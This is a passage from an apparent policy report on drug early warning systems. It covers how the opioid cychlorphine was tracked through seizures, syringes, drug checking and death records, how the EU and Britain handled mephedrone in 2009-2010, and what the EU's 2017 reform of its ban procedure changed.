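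Estonia and Latvia seized the drug almost equally often, yet only Estonia reported deaths. Sweden reported more deaths than seizures. Nobody could have estimated the harm in any of these countries from the seizures.

### Drug residues in sewage and syringes

Wastewater analysis measures drug use across a whole city. A laboratory measures the concentration of a drug, or of a substance the body turns it into, in a day's sewage. Researchers multiply the concentration by the volume of sewage to get the daily load, then divide the load by the population to compare cities. For example, if a city of half a million people produces 100 million litres of sewage a day, a concentration of 500 nanograms per litre gives a daily load of 50 grams, or 100 milligrams per 1,000 people.

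Wastewater analysis needs no arrests, patients or volunteers, but it suits established drugs better than new ones. If the people of the same city excreted half a gram of a potent new opioid a day, the sewage would contain only 5 nanograms per litre. Chemists have also so far identified cychlorphine's breakdown products only tentatively, in liver preparations. *Drug situation in Latvia* (Vanaga-Arāja, 2025) presented Riga's wastewater results for 2019 to 2024, which covered cocaine, amphetamine, methamphetamine and MDMA, but no new opioids. Analysts also can't tell from a daily load how many people took a drug, or whether somebody poured it down a drain.

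Used syringes give more specific information. In the ESCAPE project, research teams in European cities aim to collect at least 150 a year from needle exchanges and similar services, and laboratories analyse the residues. EMCDDA's *Drugs in syringes from six European cities* explains that the project was started because what people say they inject often reaches researchers late and without chemical confirmation. In the 2024 round, laboratories found 99 substances in 4,012 syringes from 23 cities, according to the EUDA's *Data from the European Syringe Collection and Analysis Project Enterprise (ESCAPE)* (2026).

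The syringes come only from people who use these services, and those who inject most often leave the most syringes. Half of the syringes contained more than one category of drug. This may mean that people mixed drugs, or that one or more people reused a syringe. Some residues may come from blood drawn into the syringe, in which case the person could have swallowed or smoked the drug earlier.

### What the Latvian syringes show

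In November and December 2024, Latvian researchers found cychlorphine in 10 of 181 syringes, or 6%. A year later they found it in 111 of 200, or 56%, although the second figure is preliminary.

Chance can't plausibly explain this rise. If each syringe were an independent sample, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be about 42 to 58 percentage points. The syringes are not independent, because one person may return many of them, but even if every five counted as only one independent sample, the interval would be about 33 to 67 points.

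A change in method is harder to rule out. ESCAPE normally calculates its percentages only from syringes that contain at least one category of drug. Vanaga-Arāja gives a total of 200 syringes for 2024, so the 181 may be the ones with drugs in them, while the 200 for 2025 may include syringes with no drugs in them. An earlier report by SPKC, Latvia's Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, did use all the syringes, and gives isotonitazene's 62 as 31%. On that basis cychlorphine's share in 2024 was 5%, and the rise is just as steep. The mix of collection sites could also have changed. In 2024 the syringes came from one fixed and four mobile needle exchanges in Riga, and opioid users may prefer some of these to others.

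The EUDA's new reference standards may also have improved testing, but the Latvian laboratory had already identified cychlorphine in the 2024 syringes. Better testing or different sites seem very unlikely to explain a tenfold increase. Cychlorphine probably became much more common among people who inject drugs and use these services.

The series counts syringes, not people, so it doesn't show that more than half of the people who inject drugs in Latvia take cychlorphine. It also can't show how many people the drug harmed, or whether China's July 2025 ban on nitazenes caused the rise. The timing fits, but cychlorphine was already in Riga months before the ban, and one measurement before the ban and one after it can't show when the rise began.

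The time advantage is also less clear than it looks. The 2024 syringes contained cychlorphine before the EUDA's formal notification of 24 February 2025, but Swedish police had already seized the drug in August 2024. Another orphine, spirochlorphine, was in 7% of the same syringes. Its formal notification followed on 15 April 2025, after Swedish police had seized 0.80 grams of powder, according to the EUDA's *Initial report on spirochlorphine* (2026). People in Riga were therefore injecting spirochlorphine more than three months before the EU network received the notification. But syringes can't provide a warning until somebody has analysed them and passed on the results, and the EUDA's overview of the 2024 round dates from June 2026.

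A yearly collection can also miss a sudden change. *Study of syringes collected in Estonian harm reduction services for drug residues* (2026), by Estonia's National Institute for Health Development (TAI), covered 349 syringes from May and June 2025. It found spirochlorphine in five syringes from the town of Kohtla-Järve but reported no cychlorphine. From August to December, EU countries recorded 16 deaths with confirmed exposure to cychlorphine, and most such deaths to date have been Estonian. The drug may have arrived in the summer, after the syringes were collected. The study could also have missed it, since only 30 of the syringes came from Kohtla-Järve. If 9% of the town's syringes had contained cychlorphine, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 6% chance of missing it.

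### Samples from the people who use drugs

Drug-checking services analyse drugs that people bring in, often before taking them. Unlike with a syringe, the buyer may be able to say what they expected the sample to be. Five EU countries reported a total of 11 cychlorphine samples that did not come from seizures, including six from drug-checking services. At least one person already knew the drug's name. One of the German samples came from a drug consumption room in Düsseldorf.

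Samples collected from people who use drugs may predate the seizures. Later reports from Austria and France suggest that cychlorphine was on the market by June 2024, two months before the Swedish seizure. The EUDA's count includes two samples collected in France but no French seizures, so the French evidence probably came from people who use drugs. The French evidence reached the EUDA only later, so the formal notification relied on the Swedish powder.

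A drug-checking service learns only about drugs from people who trust it and live nearby. *Nitazene Changes*, a data page from a US drug-checking laboratory, warns that most of its samples come from certain states and that a drug the lab has not detected may still be on the street. In Switzerland, only one of the 23 synthetic opioid cases recorded since 2019 came from drug checking, according to Infodrog's *Nouvelles substances psychoactives en Suisse* (2025). Most of the samples came from private buyers on the darknet, a hidden part of the internet.

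The Philadelphia Department of Public Health's *Drug Checking Findings* reports that the department received results for 532 samples from October to December 2025, most of them from litter, such as small bags and tubes, that its staff had picked up in public places. This method captures drugs used by people who would never visit a drug checking service, but it favours drugs that people take outdoors, and staff can't ask the buyer what the bag was supposed to contain.

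### Patients and deaths

Hospitals and poison centres can learn of harm without waiting for a drug seizure. Euro-DEN Plus, a network of selected European hospitals, collects data on drug-related emergencies, of which cocaine is a leading cause. Poison centres advise doctors and the public, so they may hear of a cluster of poisonings while the patients are still ill. But callers may know only a brand name, and patients with mild symptoms may never call.

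Symptoms can lead investigators to a drug. In autumn 2026, dozens of people had unusual and prolonged health complaints linked to a product sold openly in a Tallinn shop as legal CBD, a cannabis compound that doesn't cause a high. Tests on a joint found a semi-synthetic cannabinoid, a group that Estonia had controlled only since August, according to Daily Baltic's *Tests find banned substance in Tallinn CBD joint* (2026). Because the product appeared legal, police had little reason to seize it until customers fell ill.

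UNODC collects such cases worldwide in its Tox-Portal, the toxicology part of its Early Warning Advisory. By July 2024 the portal contained more than 8,100 cases from 31 countries. UNODC's *Current NPS Threats* (2024) analysed the data for 2023, including 386 hospital admissions. Bromazolam, a new benzodiazepine, appeared in 203 of them. The records also described how patients responded to treatment, which seized drugs cannot show. In 16 admissions involving xylazine, a veterinary sedative, all the patients had also taken other drugs. Doctors commonly gave naloxone, but it had little or no effect because xylazine is not an opioid.

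Post-mortem toxicology can link a drug to deaths but often can't establish whether the drug caused them. For 2023, the portal had 605 post-mortem cases, and in 85% of them the role of the new drug was undetermined. Laboratories named it as the cause in only 21. For cychlorphine, countries judged that the drug had caused or contributed to 17 of the 31 deaths and did not report its role in the other 14. It was the only drug found in four of the deaths.

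North America supplied 88% of the portal's post-mortem cases for 2023, so a worldwide ranking of dangerous drugs based on them would largely reflect the North American market. The next edition covered 20 laboratories in 13 countries, and 38% of its post-mortem cases involved two or more new substances (UNODC, 2025). *Increase in Fatal Overdoses Linked to Novel Synthetic Opioid N-Propionitrile Chlorphine (Cychlorphine)*, a US alert (Krotulski, Papsun and colleagues, 2026), lists similar mixtures. One case from January 2026 involved cychlorphine, fentanyl, xylazine and two benzodiazepines, which makes it hard to say what each drug contributed.

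Deaths are also a late signal. The first confirmed death involving cychlorphine in the EU occurred in August 2024, the same month as the Swedish seizure, and the next came a year later. By December 2026, Moens (2026) had reported in *Beyond Nitazenes* a series of overdoses in one Tennessee county and hundreds more deaths in the United States and Europe from the newest synthetic opioids.

### What sellers and users say

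Online shops can advertise a drug before any laboratory has a sample. Researchers can record the names that appear, then buy the products to test them. For its file on cychlorphine, the EUDA searched shops and user forums and concluded that sellers offered the drug under its own name as a "legal" substitute for controlled opioids. But an advertisement doesn't show how much a shop sells, and the label may be false. In September 2025 a person in Germany was poisoned by tablets that an online shop had sold as a benzodiazepine-like product. The tablets probably contained cychlorphine, but a search for that name would not have found them.

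Mislabelling is a wider problem with potent opioids. UNODC's *Emerging global developments* (2026) reports that 60% of nitazene samples and 38% of orphine samples were tablets, based on 2,679 synthetic opioid samples from twelve countries. It also describes powders sold as cocaine that contained opioids. People who took these products would not know to mention an opioid in a forum or to a doctor.

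Forums can still show why people seek out a drug or avoid it. In November 2025 NDEWS (2025), a US early warning network, reported fewer non-fatal nitazene overdoses and increasingly negative comments about nitazenes on Reddit. Together, the two trends make a real decline more likely. But the overdose count could also fall if nitazenes went undetected, and people who comment on Reddit may differ from those who are hospitalized.

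Surveys reach people whom police and hospitals never see, but they are slow. Vanaga-Arāja's November 2025 presentation on the Latvian drug situation included a general population survey from 2020. Vanaga-Arāja summarized the country's opioid market as a sequence from heroin to fentanyl, carfentanil and nitazenes, followed by a question mark. That month, researchers began collecting the syringes in which cychlorphine proved so common.

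Surveys also depend on people knowing what they take. In a 2023 survey of 458 people who inject drugs, nearly all of them in Riga, 0.7% named cocaine as the main drug they injected, but 38% of the Riga syringes from 2024 contained it. This may be partly because a syringe can contain traces of drugs other than the person's main one. The EUDA also suggests that the two studies may have reached different people, the market may have changed, or users may not have known what they were injecting.

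An Estonian study tested the last explanation by comparing what people said they had taken with what was in their urine. Of 350 people who inject drugs in Kohtla-Järve, 112 gave urine samples, and 22 samples contained cychlorphine. Of those who reported taking fentanyl, nitazenes or a drug known as "strong", half tested positive for cychlorphine, according to Daily Baltic's *Study finds drug users may not know which opioid they take* (2026). Sellers were apparently selling cychlorphine under the names of familiar drugs.

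Urine tests can also miss drug use. People who tested positive for cychlorphine had taken it an average of 17 hours earlier, compared with 48 hours since last use for those who reported taking a synthetic opioid but tested negative. The drug may disappear from urine within a couple of days, although some of the people who tested negative may never have taken it. Only a third of the participants gave samples, so the 22 positives can't give a reliable rate of use for the town.

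### How one event is counted twice, or not at all

The EUDA compares these sources to see whether they agree, and for cychlorphine they mostly do. Seizures rose from 18 in 2024 to 142 in 2025, deaths became frequent in the second half of 2025, and the share of syringes testing positive in Latvia grew tenfold. Police priorities could have inflated the seizure count but hardly the syringe results. Better testing could have affected all three measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if their errors were independent.

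Adding the sources together risks counting the same event twice. Countries reported 51 biological samples, 11 poisonings and 31 deaths with confirmed exposure to cychlorphine. These add up to 93, but 42 of the samples came from those poisonings and deaths, so there were only 51 separate events. Two reports about the same person are harder to spot when they contain no personal data.

The introduction to UNODC's 2024 analysis mentions more than 2,800 cases, but the detailed section counts 2,801 findings of new substances in 1,955 cases. Even a careful count of findings can overstate how many drugs people took. Laboratories found the cathinone dipentylone in 72 deaths and pentylone in 53, but the body turns dipentylone into pentylone, so a single drug can produce both findings.

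Reported events can also go uncounted. Germany's focal point reported three deaths with suspected exposure to cychlorphine, while German police told Europol of four deaths linked to the drug. The two reports probably overlap, and none of these deaths is among the 31 confirmed. The EUDA also left out three Norwegian customs seizures because no laboratory had confirmed the drug.

Latvia may have the largest gap in recorded deaths. Estonia recorded 24 deaths with confirmed exposure to cychlorphine, and it seems unlikely that Latvia had none when the drug was in more than half of the syringes tested. Latvian toxicologists have increasingly found nitazenes in drug deaths since 2022, so they do look for new opioids. They may not yet have been testing for cychlorphine, or their results may not have reached the EUDA. Reanalysing stored data or blood from Latvian deaths in 2025 could help show whether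 any involved cychlorphine.

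## How well did early warning work for mephedrone in 2009 and 2010?

British newspapers attributed too many deaths to mephedrone in 2009 and 2010, whereas the Latvian count of cychlorphine deaths, if wrong, is probably too low. The newspapers linked mephedrone to deaths on the word of relatives and friends, often before anyone had tested for it. By then the EU network had known about the drug for well over a year.

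### From a Finnish parcel to an EU decision

Finnish customs officers made the first known European find of mephedrone on 22 November 2007, when they seized 24 capsules in a parcel marked "plant food". Finland's focal point notified the EMCDDA on 7 March 2008, after a second parcel turned up, but it could name the contents only as "subcoca". On 18 April, with help from a Swedish forensic laboratory, it reported the exact chemical structures. All the capsules contained mephedrone, and some also contained ethylcathinone, according to the *Europol–EMCDDA Joint Report on a new psychoactive substance*.

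The warning about mephedrone came before its use rose sharply. The United Kingdom reported two seizures in 2008, 20 in the first half of 2009 and 600 in the second. Late in 2009, 42% of more than 2,000 clubbers in an online survey for the dance magazine Mixmag said they had tried mephedrone, and 34% had taken it in the past month. Respondents had volunteered, so the figures may overstate use among clubbers in general. But the small gap between the two percentages suggests that most of those who had tried it had started recently.

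British ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) before they ban a drug. The ACMD's *Consideration of the cathinones* (2010) gives two likely reasons for mephedrone's boom: ecstasy and cocaine had become scarce or impure, and mephedrone was legal and easy to buy online. Shops sold it as plant food, bath salts and "hoover freshener", usually labelled as not for human consumption. The EMCDDA found 31 English-language websites selling it in December 2009 and 78 in March 2010, at an average of £11.90 a gram. About half of the 78 also sold it in bulk.

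Before a 2017 reform, an EU ban required a joint report by the EMCDDA and Europol, then a risk assessment, then a decision by the Council. The two agencies could start a joint report themselves, or a majority of the Council could ask for one, but nobody did so until January 2010.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First seizure to notification | 22 November 2007 to 7 March 2008 | 106 |
| Notification to the start of work on the joint report | 7 March 2008 to 20 January 2010 | 684 |
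| Joint report | 20 January to 29 March 2010 | 68 |
| Wait for the Council to request a risk assessment | 29 March to 26 May 2010 | 58 |
| Risk assessment | 26 May to 26 July 2010 | 61 |
| Wait for the Council's decision | 26 July to 2 December 2010 | 129 |

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on mephedrone* (2010) came 1,106 days after the first seizure, and 790 of those days passed before the formal procedure began. It required every member state to control the drug. Eleven already did so under drug law, and two more under medicines law. The World Health Organization had told the EMCDDA in January 2010 that the UN system had never assessed mephedrone, and worldwide control did not follow until 2015.

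### What the risk assessment could establish

When the EMCDDA's Scientific Committee and its extra experts met in Lisbon on 15 July 2010, they had no animal studies of mephedrone's acute effects, no formal studies of its psychological effects in humans and no general population survey. Most of the research came from the United Kingdom and relied on users' own accounts. The EMCDDA's *Report on the risk assessment of mephedrone* (2011) still draws on several useful sources.

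In one case series, 72 patients came to a London hospital service after taking what they said was mephedrone. Agitation was the most common symptom, and 14% had severely raised blood pressure. Eleven were admitted, three to intensive care, and one died. But 63 had also taken something else, most often another drug or alcohol. Laboratory tests on nine patients confirmed mephedrone in seven, and in four of those it was the only drug found.

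The EMCDDA had also commissioned telephone interviews with British clubbers who used mephedrone. More than 30% of them met at least three of the standard criteria for dependence, which shows that some people had trouble stopping. The figure may overstate dependence among all users, because heavy users may have been more willing to take part.

Evidence on deaths was weaker. A British monitoring programme had received reports of 35 deaths with a suspected link to mephedrone by 31 May 2010:

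| Finding | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Tests found no mephedrone | 6 |
| Test results still pending | 7 |
| Mephedrone found, inquest or inquiry pending | 15 |
| Mephedrone the sole cause | 1 |
| Mephedrone and methadone | 1 |
| Mephedrone implicated, along with illness or other drugs | 3 |
| Death due to alcohol and GBL | 1 |
| Hanging, with mephedrone and other drugs affecting the person's mental state | 1 |

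Even the group of three looks too large. It apparently includes a death that the coroner attributed to natural causes, after a bacterial infection.

Across the EU, the committee knew of two deaths in which mephedrone appeared to be the sole cause, one British and one Swedish, and at least 37 others in which laboratories had detected it. The Swedish case, from December 2008, was an 18-year-old woman with severe brain swelling and low blood sodium. Tests found no other drug, but nobody reported how much mephedrone was present. The European total could also be too low, because Greece and Romania could not test for mephedrone in deaths and seven other member states gave the EMCDDA no information on deaths.

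The committee concluded that some users had acute problems similar to those caused by illegal stimulants, and that the drug could produce dependence. It could say almost nothing about long-term harm and drew no firm conclusions on social risks. It thought control might reduce use, but might also create an illegal market or push users towards other drugs. The Council acknowledged that the evidence was limited and justified the ban partly by "the need to apply precaution".

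### The British ban

In March 2009 the British Home Secretary asked the ACMD for advice on legal highs. The council says it first became aware of mephedrone that summer, although the British focal point had reported four capsules of it to the EMCDDA in October 2008. The council planned to deal with the cathinones next, but on 30 October 2009 Alan Johnson, by then Home Secretary, sacked its chairman, David Nutt, for saying that LSD and ecstasy were safer than alcohol. Five members resigned within two weeks. On 22 December the ACMD (2009) wrote to Johnson that it was concerned about mephedrone but had to restore its statutory membership before it could give formal advice.

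Meanwhile the press had begun covering the drug. Measham, a criminologist who sat on the council, traces the scare to the death of a girl named Gabrielle Price in November 2009 (Measham, 2010). Between January and March 2010 the EMCDDA collected more than 200 press articles on mephedrone, 161 of them British. Google searches for the drug peaked when coverage did, and four of the five most popular search terms included the word "buy". The coverage may therefore have advertised mephedrone, though reporters may also have written more about it because more people were taking it.

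In March two teenagers from Scunthorpe, Louis Wainwright and Nicholas Smith, died after reportedly taking mephedrone, and calls for a ban grew. The council met on 29 March and recommended putting mephedrone and related cathinones in Class B, the middle of three classes in British drug law. Johnson announced the ban minutes later, and it took effect on 16 April.

Two more members resigned from the council, Polly Taylor just before the meeting and Eric Carlin a few days after it. Taylor, a specialist in veterinary anaesthesia, resigned over new government rules on scientific advice, according to Chemistry World's *Rules for treatment of scientific advice in UK government unsatisfactory*. Carlin, who worked in drug prevention, resigned over the decision itself. In his letter, printed in The Independent's *Drug ban chaos after resignation of adviser*, he complained that the chair had briefed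 Johnson before members had discussed the whole report, and that members had barely considered how a ban would affect young people's behaviour.

Toxicologists later found no trace of mephedrone in either Scunthorpe teenager. Leslie Iversen, the council's new chairman, told The Independent that the deaths were not the reason for the council's advice (*Mephedrone did not kill youths, tests reveal*). He expected some false positives with a new drug, and said that amphetamines, which are related to mephedrone, had caused fewer than half of the deaths first linked to them.

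The council's written report supports Iversen on this point. In it, the council based the classification on mephedrone's similarity to amphetamines and warned that finding the drug in a body does not prove that it contributed to the death. At the time, officials had confirmed a role for mephedrone in only one British death, to which methadone also contributed. The test results therefore undermine the case for acting as urgently as ministers and the council did, though they don't refute the council's argument for classification.

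### Price, use and harm after the ban

*Mephedrone* (Winstock, Mitcheson and Marsden, 2010) reports an online survey of 150 users in June 2010, two months after the ban, and compares their answers with those from earlier surveys. The main result was that mephedrone was still available but cost twice as much. Surveying current users is a reasonable way to learn about price and supply, but it tends to miss people who gave up the drug because of the ban.

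The higher price may not have lasted. Drug workers interviewed by Power (2012) for *Rock-star amounts* said that by 2012 mephedrone was on sale for as little as £5 a gram, half the pre-ban price, and some said use was rising in their areas. These are local impressions, and a gram from a street dealer may have contained less of the drug than the very pure powder sold online before the ban. Six years after the ban, *Mephedrone use is increasing in London* (Hockenhull, Murphy and Paterson, 2016) still described a growing problem there.

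Nobody can say with confidence how the ban changed national mephedrone use. As Measham notes, the British Crime Survey, which covers the general population, added a question on mephedrone only in March 2010, the month before the ban. There was no earlier figure to compare with the results.

The evidence on harm is mixed:

- The London hospital service saw no change in the number of mephedrone patients in the first two months after the ban.
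- Enquiries to the UK's National Poisons Information Service fell sharply in April and May 2010. But they had peaked in March, before the ban, and doctors may simply have needed less advice as they got to know the drug.
- In Sweden, which controlled mephedrone as a narcotic from May 2009, calls to the poisons centre about it fell from 82 in 2008 to 18 in 2009. Over the same period, the number of blood and urine samples containing the drug rose from 133 to 157.

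The ban quickly reduced the number of websites selling mephedrone after April 2010, but the wider trade in legal highs kept growing. The EMCDDA found 170 online shops selling legal highs to EU customers in January 2010, 314 a year later and 693 in 2012. Britain had to ban naphyrone, one of the substitutes for mephedrone, in July 2010 (Thomas, James and colleagues, 2011, *Effects of legal control on enquiries to the UK National Poisons Information*). In a later report, the ACMD judged that the action on mephedrone had "gone some way to reducing the potential harms". That may be true, but the council was assessing its own advice, and the hospital and poisons data are inconclusive.

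### Were governments slow, or was the evidence too weak?

The dates up to January 2010 mostly support the view that the system warned in time and governments were slow to act. Finland classified mephedrone as a medicine in September 2008, six months after its notification, and Denmark banned it that December. Britain had the same warning and a report from its focal point, but the council that advised ministers did not take notice of the drug until the summer of 2009. The dispute over Nutt then left the council unable to give formal advice while the drug was spreading fastest.

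The EMCDDA and Europol were slow too. By the end of 2008, Sweden had recorded 82 seizures, 82 calls to its poisons centre and a death. When the two agencies finally decided to write a joint report, their six criteria included serious poisonings, the amount seized and the potential for spread. But they may not have had all the Swedish figures at the time, since they sent out their detailed questionnaire only in January 2010.

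The risk assessment itself is the best evidence for the other view, that the system lacked the facts for a sound decision. Before the British ban, researchers at King's College London described the drug's toxicity and long-term effects as largely unknown and asked for advice to users (*Experts call for urgent guidance on mephedrone*, 2010). Some of this ignorance was unavoidable, because nobody could have interviewed large numbers of British users before many people in Britain were taking the drug. But the evidence was thin partly because the agencies started so late. Toxicologists could have begun animal studies in 2008, and more laboratories could have bought reference standards. The EMCDDA did not plan its telephone interviews until March 2010, and it had the results by July.

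It is unclear whether an earlier ban would have prevented the boom. Sweden banned mephedrone almost a year before Britain, yet in 2009 it reported at least twice as many seizures per head as Britain. Swedish police had more reason to seize the drug because it was illegal there, so these figures can't show which country had more users.

Governments also had options short of a criminal ban. Colin Blakemore, a neuroscientist at Oxford, thought Britain should have put mephedrone in a "pending" category while researchers collected evidence. Shortly before the ban, the British government stopped imports and urged local authorities to use consumer law against shops that advertised the drug as fertiliser or bath salts. Because mephedrone has no known use as either, local authorities could have done this much earlier, without proof that the drug had killed anyone.

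## What did the EU's 2017 reform change?

In September 2013, almost three years after the EU banned mephedrone, the European Commission proposed to give the EU options short of a criminal ban. Its draft regulation sorted new substances by risk. Low-risk substances would stay on the market. The Commission could ban consumer sales of moderate-risk substances, but industry and researchers could still use them. Only severe-risk substances would bring criminal penalties, under a companion directive. In urgent cases, the Commission could halt consumer sales for up to a year while scientists assessed the drug.

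The graded restrictions never became law. The reform that Parliament and the member states agreed in 2017 shortened the procedure and gave the final decision to the Commission, but a criminal ban is still the only EU-wide restriction the procedure can lead to.

### Why the reform took four years

The Commission based its draft on the EU's power over the internal market, arguing that differing national bans obstructed legitimate trade. Many governments rejected this legal basis and feared that an EU finding of low risk would stop them from banning a drug at home. Their doubts about the trade argument were reasonable. The European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledged in *Regulation 2017/2101* (2017), which eventually replaced the draft, that only "a small number" of new substances can have commercial and industrial uses.

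In 2016 the Commission dropped the market restrictions and proposed a narrower regulation on early warning and risk assessment, leaving the ban to the companion directive. Parliament had voted on that directive in April 2014, but the Council adopted its position only on 25 September 2017. Parliament passed the regulation on 24 October by 609 votes to 19, with 29 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *New psychoactive substances* (2017).

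The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 had abolished the treaty articles behind the old procedure, but the Council kept using it to ban drugs. Parliament sued, and in April 2015 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the bans on two stimulants, 4-methylamphetamine and 5-IT, because the Council should have consulted Parliament first. In December the court annulled a decision on four more drugs. It kept the bans in force until the Council replaced them, and the annex to *Directive (EU) 2017/2103* (2017) lists all six drugs under decisions from 2015. The Council could still use the old procedure, but it now had to consult Parliament before each new ban.

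### Four sets of rules

The EU has had four legal regimes for new drugs: the 1997 Joint Action, Council Decision 2005/387/JHA, the two laws of 2017, and the 2023 regulation on the EUDA.

| | 1997 | 2005 | 2017 (applied from November 2018) | 2023 (applied from July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a first report | No such report | EMCDDA and Europol, or a majority of the Council | EMCDDA, the Commission or a majority of member states | EUDA, the Commission or a majority of member states |
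| Time for the first report | – | 6 weeks for states to send data, then 4 to write it | 5 weeks; 6 for similar substances | Same |
| Who requests a risk assessment | One member state or the Commission | A majority of the Council, if the Commission or a quarter of its members are in favour | The Commission | The Commission |
| Time to request it | No limit | 4 weeks to declare support; no limit for the Council's vote | 2 weeks | Same |
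| Time for the risk assessment | No limit | 12 weeks | 6 weeks; the Commission can extend it | Same |
| Time for a decision | 1 month to propose a ban; no limit for the Council | 6 weeks to propose a ban; no limit for the Council | "Without undue delay"; 6 weeks to explain a refusal | Unchanged |
| Who decides | The Council, unanimously | The Council, by qualified majority | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects within 2 months (extendable to 4) | Unchanged |
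| Time for states to comply | Set in each decision | 1 year from the decision | 6 months from entry into force | Unchanged |

Under the 1997 rules, any single government could obtain an assessment of a drug or veto a ban on it. By October 2003 the EU had examined five drugs and controlled two of them, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2003). The 2005 rules removed the veto and set a deadline for the risk assessment.

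The 2017 reform halved the time allowed for the expert work, up to a finished risk assessment, from 26 weeks under the 2005 rules to 13. The 26 weeks did not include any wait for the Council to vote. But none of the four regimes limits how long the agency may wait before it decides that a drug deserves a report. Mephedrone spent 684 days at that stage, more than at all the other stages combined.

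### From the initial report to national law

The reform needed two laws because the EU has separate powers over health and crime. The regulation rests on the EU's health powers, which don't allow it to harmonise national laws. The ban therefore has to come from the directive, which rests on the EU's powers over serious cross-border crime.

A drug enters the procedure when the agency, the Commission or a majority of member states thinks it may pose health or social risks at EU level. The agency then asks the European Medicines Agency whether the drug is a medicine and Europol whether criminal groups are involved. It also asks the EU agencies for chemicals, disease control and food safety for any data they have. From the day it sends these requests, the agency has five weeks to produce the initial report, which replaced the joint report.

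The Commission then has two weeks to ask for a risk assessment. It may do so only if the initial report gives reason to believe that the drug could pose "severe" public health risks, a stricter test than the one for preparing the report. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to explain a decision not to ask.

The agency's Scientific Committee carries out the assessment. Under the 2017 regulation, the agency's director could add outside experts from a list that the Management Board approved every three years. The committee must consider all its members' opinions, and the agency must identify useful further studies.

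The law no longer expressly requires the committee to consider what a ban would do. The 1997 rules required it to consider the possible consequences of prohibition, and the 2005 rules required a section on options for control and their consequences. The 2017 list of report contents includes neither requirement, though it allows "other relevant information". In practice the agency has continued to address the question. The EMCDDA's *Risk Assessment Report on isotonitazene*, the first under the new procedure, discusses the potential implications of control. But the rules allow a future committee to omit the subject, which seems a mistake because bans so often push sellers towards substitutes.

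If the Commission decides on a ban, it adopts a delegated directive, a law that it makes under a power lent to it by Parliament and the Council. This one adds the drug to the annex of the 2004 Framework Decision. Before adopting it, the Commission must consult experts from the member states and take three matters into account:

- whether the drug's use, availability and potential to spread are significant
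- whether its harm to health is life-threatening, meaning that it is likely to cause death, severe disease, severe impairment or a significant spread of infection
- whether its social harm is severe, for example because it leads to violence or to systematic organised crime

Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend the period by another two. The wait ends early if both tell the Commission they won't object. Before the reform, a ban needed a qualified majority in the Council. Now blocking one takes a qualified majority in the Council or a majority of all members of Parliament.

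The directive enters into force twenty days after publication, and member states then have six months to change their laws. Denmark has an opt-out from this area of EU law and remains bound only by the Framework Decision as it stood before the reform, so a new listing doesn't oblige it to act. Ireland could also have stayed out but chose to take part.

### Similar drugs, UN reviews and medicines

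When several drugs have similar chemical structures, the agency has six weeks instead of five to produce its initial reports. It can cover the drugs in a combined report or in separate ones, provided it keeps the characteristics of each drug distinct. The Commission can also ask for a combined risk assessment, which has the same six-week limit as an assessment of one drug.

The agency wrote a separate initial report and risk assessment report for each of the cathinones 3-MMC and 3-CMC. The committee covered both drugs in one two-day meeting, and the Commission banned them in a single directive. Handling the drugs together saves time, but it is not a group ban, because each drug gets its own entry in the annex.

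The regulation rules out a risk assessment in three situations, two of which involve the UN system. In one, the World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD) has already published a critical review with a recommendation. In the other, the UN has decided not to control the drug. These two rules avoid duplicate work and conflicting conclusions, but the EU can still carry out its own assessment if it has enough data to justify one.

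The UN exclusions have not been much of an obstacle. The ECDD reviewed 3-MMC in November 2016, could not agree and postponed its opinion. Five years later, the EU made its own assessment. In *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/1326* (2022), the Commission cited significant new information from the member states. The synthetic cannabinoid MDMB-4en-PINACA had already been recommended for UN control when the Commission banned it in *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2021/802* (2021). The Commission considered the matter too urgent to wait for the UN.

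The remaining exclusion covers medicines and has no exception. The committee may not assess the active substance in a human or veterinary medicine that is authorised, is awaiting authorisation or has had its authorisation suspended, or in a product under clinical trial. This protects patients' access to useful drugs, but any EU-wide ban on these substances has to come through the UN, however widely people misuse them. The 2005 rules also excluded any substance used to manufacture a medicine, even if the finished product did not contain it.

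### What the EU has controlled since 2018

The Commission first used its new power in December 2018, when it added to the annex five drugs that the Council had already banned under the old rules: furanylfentanyl, cyclopropylfentanyl, methoxyacetylfentanyl, ADB-CHMINACA and CUMYL-4CN-BINACA. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022), they had been missing because the Council banned them while the law was changing.

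By January 2026 eight drugs had come under control through the full new procedure:

| Drugs | Date of adoption | From risk report to adoption | From adoption to publication | National laws due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonitazene (nitazene) | 2 September 2020 | 96 days | 72 days | 3 June 2021 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA and 4F-MDMB-BICA (synthetic cannabinoids) | 12 March 2021 | 93 days | 69 days | 9 December 2021 |
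| 3-MMC and 3-CMC (cathinones) | 18 March 2022 | 113 days | 133 days | 18 February 2023 |
| 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC (cathinones) | 14 October 2025 | 140 days | 70 days | 12 July 2026 |

The Commission decided to ban two orphines in December 2026, and these will bring the total to ten if neither Parliament nor the Council objects (European Commission, *Commission decides to ban two harmful new synthetic opioids*, 2026).

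The reform has not led to more EU bans. There were 18 in thirteen and a half years under the 2005 rules, or about 1.3 a year, and eight in just over seven years under the new rules, or about 1.1 a year. The Commission adopted none between March 2022 and October 2025, although the early warning system still reported dozens of new drugs a year. UN control can make an EU ban unnecessary, as it did for HHC, so the number of EU bans is a poor measure of how many drugs became illegal.

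The institutions have met the deadlines that the law sets in weeks. For the first three files in the table, the Commission requested the assessments after 14, 14 and 9 days, against a limit of 14. The agency delivered its risk reports after 42, 42 and 29 days, against a limit of 42. The three files took between 38 and 56 days from initial report to risk report, compared with 119 days for mephedrone.

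The Commission's own step is slower and is the only one without a fixed deadline. If the Commission refuses to ban a drug, it must explain why within six weeks, but all four of its decisions to ban a drug took more than twice that long. They took 111 days on average, not much less than the 129 days the Council took to decide on mephedrone.

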